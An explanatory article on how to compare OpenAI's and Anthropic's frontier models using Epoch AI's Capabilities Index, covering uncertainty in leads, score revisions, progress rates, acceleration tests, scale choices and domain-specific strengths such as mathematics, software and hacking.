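Fable 5's record score put Anthropic back in first place by 0.77 points, or 0.29 of a standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that Fable 5 is really ahead is about 61%, not much better than chance.

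The same calculation for other dates shows which leads were solid:

| Date | Best models | OpenAI's lead | Probability that OpenAI was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 8.4 | over 99% |
| 24 Feb 2025 | o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9 | 74% |
| 24 Nov 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | 73% |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.8 | over 99% |
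| 9 Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | −0.8 | 39% |

These figures are approximate because the errors aren't independent. A mistake in the anchors or in a benchmark's difficulty can raise or lower both scores together. If the errors in the two June scores had a correlation of 0.5, the probability that Fable 5 was ahead would rise from 61% to 66%, and at 0.8 it would be 74%. The correlation could also be negative if the models are good at different things, because a fit that gives more weight to mathematics might raise one score and lower the other. At −0.5 the probability would be 59%.

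Published intervals don't include the correlation between the two scores, so answering the question properly requires their joint distribution, which describes the plausible values of both scores together. For the September table, Epoch AI refit the index 500 times on randomly resampled data, a technique called the bootstrap. Someone with those refits could count how often Fable 5 scored higher. Draws from the Bayesian version of the index can be used the same way.

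The first published comparisons came in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The 72% figure is the relevant one for comparing the labs, because Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's stronger model at the time.

When either lab has several models near the top, a comparison of the labs needs to use the highest-scoring model from each lab in each draw. At the end of July 2026, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 were within a point of each other, as were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing only the top model from each lab by published score would ignore the chance that either lab's second-ranked model was actually its best.

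### Scores that change after the fact

Because Epoch AI fits all its data together, a model's score can change long after its release. The index has also grown, from 41 benchmarks in an earlier edition to 59 now.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reported a score of 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro soon after its release. The model's score was 160 by June and is 161.71 in the September table. Fable 5 rose from 161 to 162.48 between June and September. Both scores rose by similar amounts over that period, so the gap between the models barely changed. But comparing Fable 5's September score with GPT-5.5 Pro's first score would give a lead of about 3.5 points, more than four times the lead within the September edition.

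Smaller models can move further. GPT-5 mini scored 141.96 in an earlier edition and 145.91 in September, a rise of almost 4 points.

The switch to the Bayesian method in November could also have changed scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores moved by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and that no leading model's score changed notably. A 1-point change is small compared with several years of progress, but it is larger than many of the release-day gaps between OpenAI and Anthropic.

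The new method's program records a perfect score as 99.9%, and Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. For example, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.1, a perfect score recorded as 99.9% fits best with a capability about 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If it were recorded as 99%, the best fit would be about 17 points above.

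In a full fit, other results would usually outweigh one perfect score. But the newest models are most likely to get perfect scores, so the choice of cut-off matters most at the top of the scale. A careful analyst would rerun the fit with a different cut-off before relying on a small lead.

### Who has led, and for how long

GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest stay was o1's, at just over three months. The article takes the faster turnover as a sign that competition has become much fiercer.

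The September table gives the same count, 17 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus through Fable 5, and nearly the same median time in the lead, 48 days. In eight of the 17 cases, one OpenAI model replaced another, as when GPT-5 overtook o3-pro. The lead passed from one company to another only nine times, and a company typically held it for about 11 weeks.

OpenAI held first place for 668 of the 831 days (80%) between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5. Anthropic held it for 15% and Google for 5%. OpenAI led Anthropic without a break for 635 days, from September 2024 to June 2026. A short median stay in first place therefore reflects how often labs release models more than how often they overtake each other.

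The count of 17 is also fragile. Four of the new leaders won by less than 1 point and nine by less than 2, so shifts of the size seen between editions could remove some from the list or add others. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.32 points, with an interval almost 7 points wide.

A score revision can erase a record. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a new high of 155.6 in an earlier edition of the ECI, but the September edition lowers its score by about 0.6 points to 154.98, just below the 155.07 of GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out two months before it. The number of lead changes also depends on which models are included. Without the Pro versions, the lead changes 15 times instead of 17, and o3 replaces o1 as the model with the second-longest time in the lead.

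Three more models have taken the lead since the September table. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166, Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. By release date, Fable 5.1 led for two days, but hardly anyone could have noticed at the time because testers need longer than that to produce enough results for a score.

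Claude Opus 5.5 came out later in September but did not take the lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. The previous high was Astra's, which the November edition revised from 166 to 169. The lead has now passed between models 20 times and between companies 11 times. The median time in the lead is still seven weeks.

Anthropic's 5-point lead over OpenAI is its largest in any of these scores, and equals about four months of progress at the recent pace. It is also more certain than the June lead. If the difference had a standard error of 3 points, slightly more than in the June calculation, the probability that Fable 5.2 is really ahead of Astra would be about 95%. The lead is also consistent with Fable 5.2's first place on Artificial Analysis's index.

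The size of the jump is more doubtful. Epoch AI's September trend predicted a score of about 168 for a record-setting model in early November, with a 90% range up to about 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range. As with other early records, its score is more likely to be too high than too low, and its lead may shrink as more results come in.

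## Comparing how fast two labs improve

A big jump such as Fable 5.2's doesn't show that Anthropic is improving faster than OpenAI, because a rate of progress depends on where the measurement starts as well as where it ends. The simplest version uses a lab's first and last records in some period:

rate of progress = (last score − first score) / years between them

In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, OpenAI rose from 136.64 with o1-mini to 161.71 with GPT-5.5 Pro, a gain of 25.07 points in 588 days, or 15.6 points a year. Anthropic rose from 134.29 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 162.48 with Claude Fable 5, a gain of 28.19 points in 595 days, or 17.3 points a year. On these figures Anthropic improved faster, but if its series ends twelve days earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, its rate falls to 14.7 points a year, which is slower than OpenAI's.

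### Fitting a line to ten models

The end-point method ignores every model between the first and the last. A regression uses them all, by finding the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the scores:

rate = Σ(t − t̄)(C − C̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is a model's release date in years, C is its score, and the bars mark averages. Each lab's trajectory has just ten models in this period. The line rises 14.1 points a year for OpenAI and 15.4 for Anthropic.

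| Method | OpenAI, points a year | Anthropic, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| End points | 15.6 ± 2.4 | 17.3 ± 3.4 |
| End points, without Fable 5 | 15.6 ± 2.4 | 14.7 ± 3.1 |
| Regression | 14.1 ± 1.5 | 15.4 ± 2.0 |
| Regression, without Fable 5 | 14.1 ± 1.5 | 14.3 ± 1.7 |

The regression rate is less sensitive than the end-point rate to which models are included. Dropping Fable 5 lowers Anthropic's end-point rate by 2.6 points a year but its regression rate by only about 1, and the order of the labs stays the same. OpenAI's regression rate is lower than its end-point rate because o1-mini lies 0.9 points below the fitted line and GPT-5.5 Pro lies 1.6 above it.

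All the margins are rough 90% intervals. The end-point margins come from the published intervals of the first and last scores, and the regression margins come from the scatter of the ten scores around the line. By regression, Anthropic is improving 1.3 points a year faster, with a margin of about 2.4 points either way. It could be improving nearly 4 points a year faster or 1 point a year slower, so the data don't show which lab is improving faster.

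Even these margins are probably too narrow. The regression treats the ten scores as independent, although each record has to beat the one before it, and a mistake in one benchmark's difficulty can move several neighbouring models together. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues dropped a random set of benchmarks and refitted their scale, 100 times over. The frontier's yearly gain had a median of 0.54 on their raw scale, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. That is about 20% either way, or nearly 3 points a year on a rate of 14. (Much of this error would move both labs' rates in the same direction, so it matters less for the difference between them.)

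Epoch AI's 500 refits of the index would give better intervals. Epoch AI already fits a line to the frontier in each refit and takes the middle 90% of the resulting rates. Fitting a separate line for each lab instead, and subtracting one lab's rate from the other's within each refit, would account for errors the labs share.

### The frontier trend, and why a lab that starts behind looks fast

The frontier's trend of 14 points a year covers only reasoning models. Epoch AI fits a separate line to the 10 non-reasoning records from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which rises only 6 points a year. The categories are approximate because Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning.

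Reasoning models also brought a one-off jump. When OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at about 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals roughly nine months of progress at the older rate.

That jump makes the end-point rates above unfair to OpenAI, because its series starts after the jump, with o1-mini, while Anthropic's starts with a non-reasoning model and so includes Anthropic's own jump. If both series start with each lab's first record-setting reasoning model, the rates are 15.6 for OpenAI and 16.1 for Anthropic. If both start with each lab's last record-setting non-reasoning model, the rates are 19.1 for OpenAI and 17.3 for Anthropic. OpenAI's rate rises that much even though its series starts only 37 days earlier, with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

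Choosing the same dates for both labs removes this problem but exposes another. Over a shared period, the difference between two labs' rates is simply the change in the gap between them:

difference in rates = change in the point gap / years

OpenAI led by 6.6 points on 12 September 2024, and Anthropic led by 0.8 on 9 June 2026. The gap moved by 7.4 points in 1.74 years, so Anthropic improved 4.3 points a year faster (18.7 against 14.4). This difference in rates restates the fact that Anthropic was behind and caught up. It doesn't imply that Anthropic will keep pulling ahead at that rate, because part of the gain may have come from adopting an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work.

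The fairest period to compare starts when the labs were nearly level. Anthropic and OpenAI were 0.3 points apart when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, and 0.8 points apart when it released Fable 5. Between those dates, Anthropic gained 15.8 points a year and OpenAI gained 15.6. If the period is extended to November 2026, when Fable 5.2 led by 5 points, Anthropic improved faster by a little under 2 points a year. That figure probably overstates Anthropic's advantage, because it combines two editions of the index and the longer period ends with a new Anthropic record.

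### Testing for acceleration

An average rate can hide a change of pace. The usual test fits two straight lines that meet at a break:

C = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t*)

The rate of progress is b before the break date t* and b + c after it, so progress speeds up by a factor of (b + c)/b. Epoch AI fitted this curve to the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. On that date, the fitted rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85.

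A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone is not evidence of a bend. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise a line for each extra number that has to be estimated. The bent line scored lower, which is better, on both measures: 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

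That is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the timing and size of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the factor runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before o1-mini. The estimated break is probably early because the two lines have to meet. They can't represent a sudden jump, so the fit has to steepen early to reach the first reasoning models.

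Ho and colleagues checked how reliable such a test is by running it on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They simulated a steady trend in capability whose pace suddenly doubled, gave each simulated model a random quarter of the benchmarks, and then fitted the scale and the two lines to the resulting scores. With moderate noise, the test detected the doubling within two to three months if every model had sped up. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

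Ho and colleagues also simulated data with no acceleration, and the test still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. A positive result is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled, and the test always detects a real doubling. A positive result raises that probability only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating the method as a prompt for further investigation.

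On real data, their test found a break in April 2024, when the frontier's rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as the alarm threshold. This is close to Epoch AI's 1.85, but the two results share most of their data and method, so they don't confirm each other independently.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test because it compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far its predictions were from the scores over the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process.

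Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from question-level results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit these three best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the current rate of improvement is still uncertain.

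The fourth measure used results from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those that recent training has focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change. But the other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and labs can easily train on them, so progress may not have sped up equally in work that is harder to mark.

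Tests of a single lab have even less data. One of the simulations by Ho and colleagues had 600 models over ten years, or 60 a year, whereas Epoch AI's table has about 12 OpenAI models a year. With so few points, a dramatic break is easy to find. OpenAI gained 9.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 Pro and 21.1 from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, which looks like a 2.2-fold acceleration. Starting the first period three months earlier, at o1-mini instead of o1, reduces the factor to 1.6.

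### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic runs this kind of test on its own models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic introduced a private version of the ECI called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic fits two lines to the scores of its best model to date, at that model's best settings, and divides the late rate of improvement by the early rate to get what it calls the slope ratio.

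Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of third-party notes on the system card, lists the rates from its chart:

| Break at | Early rate, AECI points a year | Late rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

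The early rates barely differ. The late rates depend heavily on Mythos Preview, which is the only model that determines the late line when the break is at Opus 4.6. Its score is very uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic found the ratio fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks and models, but it still regards the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

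The next model didn't continue the steeper line. A comment under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a LessWrong post about the jump, quotes Anthropic's later figures, which use a line through eight earlier models that rises 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, which is within the error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 also scored below Mythos Preview and so left the ratios unchanged. These results fit a single large jump better than a lasting change of pace. But neither Opus model was Anthropic's strongest, so the results are weak evidence about how fast its best models were improving.

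Anthropic calculates the ratio because its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI doing AI research. It concluded that human researchers were responsible for the bend. Its most direct evidence is interviews with the people behind the advances, who reported little help from AI. It also argued that the bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview was available, and that several early claims of major contributions by the model proved overstated when examined. Staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity from using Mythos Preview, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, since research also needs computing power.

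The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check the most important part. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't publish the details of the advances because the research is sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information. It also has an interest in finding that it hasn't crossed its own threshold.

AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 an AECI score of 155.5 and Mythos Preview 158.3, using 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. On the public ECI, Opus 4.8 has 157.73 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.71. Someone who mixed the two scales would conclude that Mythos Preview was barely better than Opus 4.8 and more than 3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Most of the AECI's data on Claude models comes from private tests, which are linked to the public data by only a few shared models and evaluations. A small error in these links could shift or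 stretch all of Anthropic's scores relative to its rivals'.

Shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change the ratio of the two labs' slopes, since a stretch multiplies both slopes equally. So the ratio is easier to compare across scales than the scores are. But it depends on a point representing the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Comparing how fast two labs improve assumes that equal distances on the scale represent equal gains in capability, but they need not. Benchmark results show which models do better, but capability has no natural unit like the metre. An analyst can replace every capability and difficulty with another number that preserves their order, adjust the curve that turns them into predicted scores, and predict the same benchmark results. The new scale would have different distances between models, and therefore different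 rates of improvement.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, doubles roughly every five ECI points. If Lab X rises from 140 to 150 on the ECI in the same year that Lab Y rises from 150 to 159, Lab X has improved more on that scale. But if capability is taken to be proportional to time horizon, with an ECI score of 130 counting as 1 unit, Lab X gains 12 units, from 4 to 16, while Lab Y gains 40, from 16 to about 56. Lab Y has then improved more, even though both scales rank every model identically. The choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to be speeding up, since a lab that gains a steady 14 ECI points a year would be accelerating on the second scale.

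Epoch AI gives three reasons for its claim that the ECI is linear. On any one benchmark, a given increase in ECI always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Equal increases in ECI also correspond to roughly equal percentage increases in the time horizon. Finally, the scores of frontier models follow fairly straight lines over time, although the fit uses no dates.

None of this proves that equal steps on the scale are equally valuable. The comparison with time horizons works only if we use the logarithm of the horizon, and using the logarithm is a choice. A straight line over time also can't show that progress is steady if we trust the scale because it produces a straight line.

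Checks by Ho and colleagues give little reason to prefer one spacing of the capability scale over another. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). On a single benchmark, rises from 50% to 60% and from 88% to 98% are equal steps on the straight line, but on the S-curve the second is almost five times as large. The two curves therefore differ most for models near the top of a test, where the leading labs' newest models often are.

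The benchmarks' adjustable slopes also make it possible to rescale parts of the scale without worsening the fit. Suppose someone compressed the scale above 150, so that every 12 old points became 10 new ones. A benchmark whose useful range lay entirely above 150 would fit just as well with a steeper slope. The change would show only in benchmarks that separate models on both sides of 150, and few cover such a wide range.

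This squeeze would lower OpenAI's end-point rate from 15.6 to 14.4 points a year and Anthropic's from 17.3 to 16.0. The difference between the labs hardly changes, because both passed through nearly the same scores. Rescaling could more easily overturn a claim that the whole frontier has accelerated, because that claim depends on comparing early progress at the bottom of the scale with later progress at the top. At the extreme, an analyst could replace each score with the date when the frontier first reached it. The frontier would then advance by exactly one year per year and could never appear to accelerate.

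| Comparison | Unchanged by shifting or stretching the scale | Unchanged by any rescaling that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|
| Which lab has the better model on a given date | Yes | Yes |
| How many days one lab took to match the other's score | Yes | Yes |
| The gap in points | No | No |
| Which lab has the higher regression rate | Yes | No |
| The ratio of late to early progress | Yes | No |

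The second row applies to the strict rule for time lags. Allowing a tolerance of one point brings the unit back in.

If a lab starts below its rival and finishes above it, it has gained more in total on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Anthropic did this between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, going from 130.00 to 162.48 while OpenAI went from 136.64 to 161.71. However, this conclusion depends on the order of the scores being correct, and the probability that Anthropic's Fable 5 was really better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was only about 61%.

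## When one number misrepresents a lab

Models with opposite strengths can have the same ECI score, yet ranking two labs assumes that one number can describe each of their models. How much this matters depends on how strongly abilities in different fields are correlated.

### The case for a single score

Models that rank high on one benchmark generally rank high on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (the description of the method puts the number of benchmarks at 15). The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same field, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

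However, a wide range of release dates inflates these figures, just as it inflated the agreement between Zhu's price scale and the ECI. METR's results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Suppose that scores on two tests depend on general capability plus a separate skill for each test, and that the three are unrelated. Then:

correlation = G² / (G² + S²)

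Suppose each separate skill has a spread (standard deviation) of 3 points among the models. If the models come from several years and their general capability has a spread of 10 points, the correlation between scores on two tests is 0.92. If they are all rivals from the same few months and that spread is 2 points, the correlation is 0.31. The separate skills vary equally in both cases, but the large differences in general capability between old and new models hide that variation in the first.

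Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's current models is like the second case. The high correlations justify using one number to describe years of progress, but they're much weaker evidence that two close rivals would rank in the same order on a different set of tests.

### What is left after general capability

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for further dimensions in a table of scores. It first finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that spreads the models out most. It then finds the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variance and is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If all benchmarks rose and fell together, the first component would account for all the variance.

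Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the ECI's data in 2025. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model scores higher on it by doing better at almost anything. All the other components share the remaining half. Epoch AI charted the second component's size without stating a percentage and called it "borderline significant", meaning that it was barely larger than random data would produce. These benchmarks had the largest weights in it:

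| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predict simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | −0.26 |

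A model scores high on this component if, relative to its general level, it is good at working through tasks step by step and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The bottom five were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, isn't among the benchmarks with the largest weights, even though Claude has a reputation for coding.

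Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores before running the analysis, and it estimated them from each model's five nearest neighbours in the data. If a Claude model's neighbours are mostly other Claude models, this step could make Claude models look more alike than they are.

Models may also be growing more specialised. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. The first component accounted for as much as 92% of the variance up to early 2024, then fell to about 64% as reasoning models appeared. With only 39 models, the result is suggestive at best, and the fall could partly reflect a change in how widely the models varied in general capability.

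### Does the ECI underrate Claude?

A second component isn't enough to show that the ECI underrates Claude, because Claudiness combines strengths with weaknesses. Claude's score would rise if the index gave more weight to office tasks and fall if it gave more weight to vision.

The ECI could still favour one kind of specialist by accident, because steeper benchmarks count for more. Suppose one model performs at 155 on software and 145 on mathematics, and another does the reverse. If the mathematics benchmark is twice as steep and equally noisy, its result gets about four times the weight when both models score near the middle. The software specialist then scores 147 overall and the mathematics specialist 153. With equal weights, both would score 150. To find out whether something like this happens to Claude, someone would have to refit the index with equal weights for each field.

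The problem is clearer with hacking. The ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a lab whose models are unusually good at hacking gets almost no credit for it. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field.

### Finding a lab's strengths from prediction errors

The fitted index predicts a score for every model on every benchmark. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 takes a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. Its predicted score is 62%. If it actually scores 75%, the residual is +13 percentage points, and this benchmark alone would give the model an ECI of about 156.

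Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google more on images. Their caution is justified, since a better harness or leaked solutions could also push a model's score on one test above the prediction. A pattern across several benchmarks in a field, and across several of a lab's models, would be more convincing.

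Residuals also understate specialisation, because the fit includes the score it is predicting. If a model has four equally informative results, each one supplies a quarter of its capability estimate, so its residual is only three-quarters of the gap between that result and the average of the other three. Refitting without the benchmark being predicted avoids this.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, used residuals to measure each lab's balance between coding and scientific reasoning. Amin took 34 models from 10 labs and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, from its score on SWE-bench Verified:

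GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

A model above the line is better at science than its coding score predicts. On average, Anthropic's models were 6.9 percentage points below the line and OpenAI's were 3.1 above it.

These averages are a poor guide to individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, but Claude Opus 4.6 was about 3.4 points above it, slightly further above than OpenAI's average. The typical distance from the line was 8.2 points across all the models, so most of the labs' averages are well within ordinary scatter. Running GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning effort moved it 7.8 points towards science without any retraining, which is most of the 10-point difference between the two labs. Most of the scores were also self-reported, and one of the two tests is SWE-bench Verified, which has many faulty tasks.

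### Separate scores for mathematics, software and hacking

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. For the mathematics and software engineering indices, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model needs results on at least two of those benchmarks. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

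Epoch AI had to use a different method for the cybersecurity index because the general index included so little cybersecurity data. It added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, refitted all the data together using its older least-squares method, and then estimated the cybersecurity scores.

Each index uses the same two anchor models as the general ECI, so all of them rise at the same overall pace by design. Epoch AI therefore warns against using the indices to compare long-term progress between fields.

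The anchors can also distort comparisons between a model's field score and its general score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the most Claude-like models in the PCA, and GPT-5 one of the least. Suppose software benchmarks alone would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 131 and GPT-5 at 149. Moving them to 130 and 150 stretches an 18-point distance to 20 points. A newer model that performs at 160 on software then gets:

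130 + 20 × (160 − 131) / 18 ≈ 162

That model appears 2 points better at software than it is in general, whichever lab made it. So the safest comparison is between two labs' recent models on the same field index, because the stretch affects both.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' field scores with their general scores in May. Most generations, including recent ones, had scored higher in software engineering than they did generally. The mathematics deficit seemed to be shrinking, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within 1 point of their general scores. A 1-point difference is too small to measure, since the 90% interval for Opus 4.7's general score alone was 3.6 points wide in the September table.

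A month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hardest mathematics tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% as recently as early 2026, The Decoder notes. That result may come from the original version of the test, but correcting for that version's faulty problems would raise the score to about 17% at most. By September, OpenAI was ahead in mathematics again with GPT-6 Astra, though the model did not lead on software engineering, according to Jaeho Lee.

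Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the hacking capabilities of two models from April. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Anthropic probably led, though the intervals overlap. Some early comparisons found the models about equal because they used an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

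Even a score for a single field can combine different skills. Epoch AI's cybersecurity benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. They are weaker evidence of whether it can find new weaknesses, and Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding them. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms when tested on the heavily audited code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

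The latest results on single tests don't give a simple profile of either lab. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Astra scored 57.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Vellum, an AI software vendor. The computer-use tests that helped to define Claudiness in 2025 may no longer favour Claude either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and describes its results as state of the art. Vision may still be a relative weakness for Anthropic. Surge AI, a data company, reports in *DAYJOB* that Astra scored 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.3% on Chartography, its test of reading specialist charts.

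| Field | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Months ahead of trend | Mythos Preview: 7 | GPT-5.5: 3 |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Fable 5: 88% | GPT-5.5: about 75% |
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Fable 5.1: 55.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 57.7% |
| Chart reading | Chartography | Opus 5.5: 66.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 71% |

The rows compare different generations of models, so they can't be added up to decide which lab is ahead overall.

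How quickly the mathematics gap changed is a clue to why one dimension explains so much. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but labs work on all of them at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, where a lab is weak in a field mostly because it has invested elsewhere, and could improve quickly once it gives that field attention.

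### Models with more than one kind of capability

Instead of building a separate index for each field, a researcher can estimate several abilities together. With two abilities, the usual formula becomes:

expected score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the benchmark depends on each, and d sets its difficulty. A benchmark with a large a₁ and an a₂ of zero measures only the first ability.

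Benchmark scores alone can't determine what the underlying abilities are. Suppose a model has a coding ability of 6 and a mathematics ability of 2. We could also describe it as having an average ability of 4 and a difference of 4 between coding and mathematics, and after adjusting the benchmark weights, both descriptions would predict the same scores. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) solve this by choosing some benchmarks in advance to measure only one ability each, so labels such as "reasoning" depend partly on which benchmarks the researchers choose.

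A four-axis Bayesian extension of the ECI includes people as test-takers alongside AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science, whereas many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. The extension produced separate axes for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, multi-step tasks and older question-answering tests. In summer 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge but still below experts on abstract puzzles. The four-axis fit also predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did.

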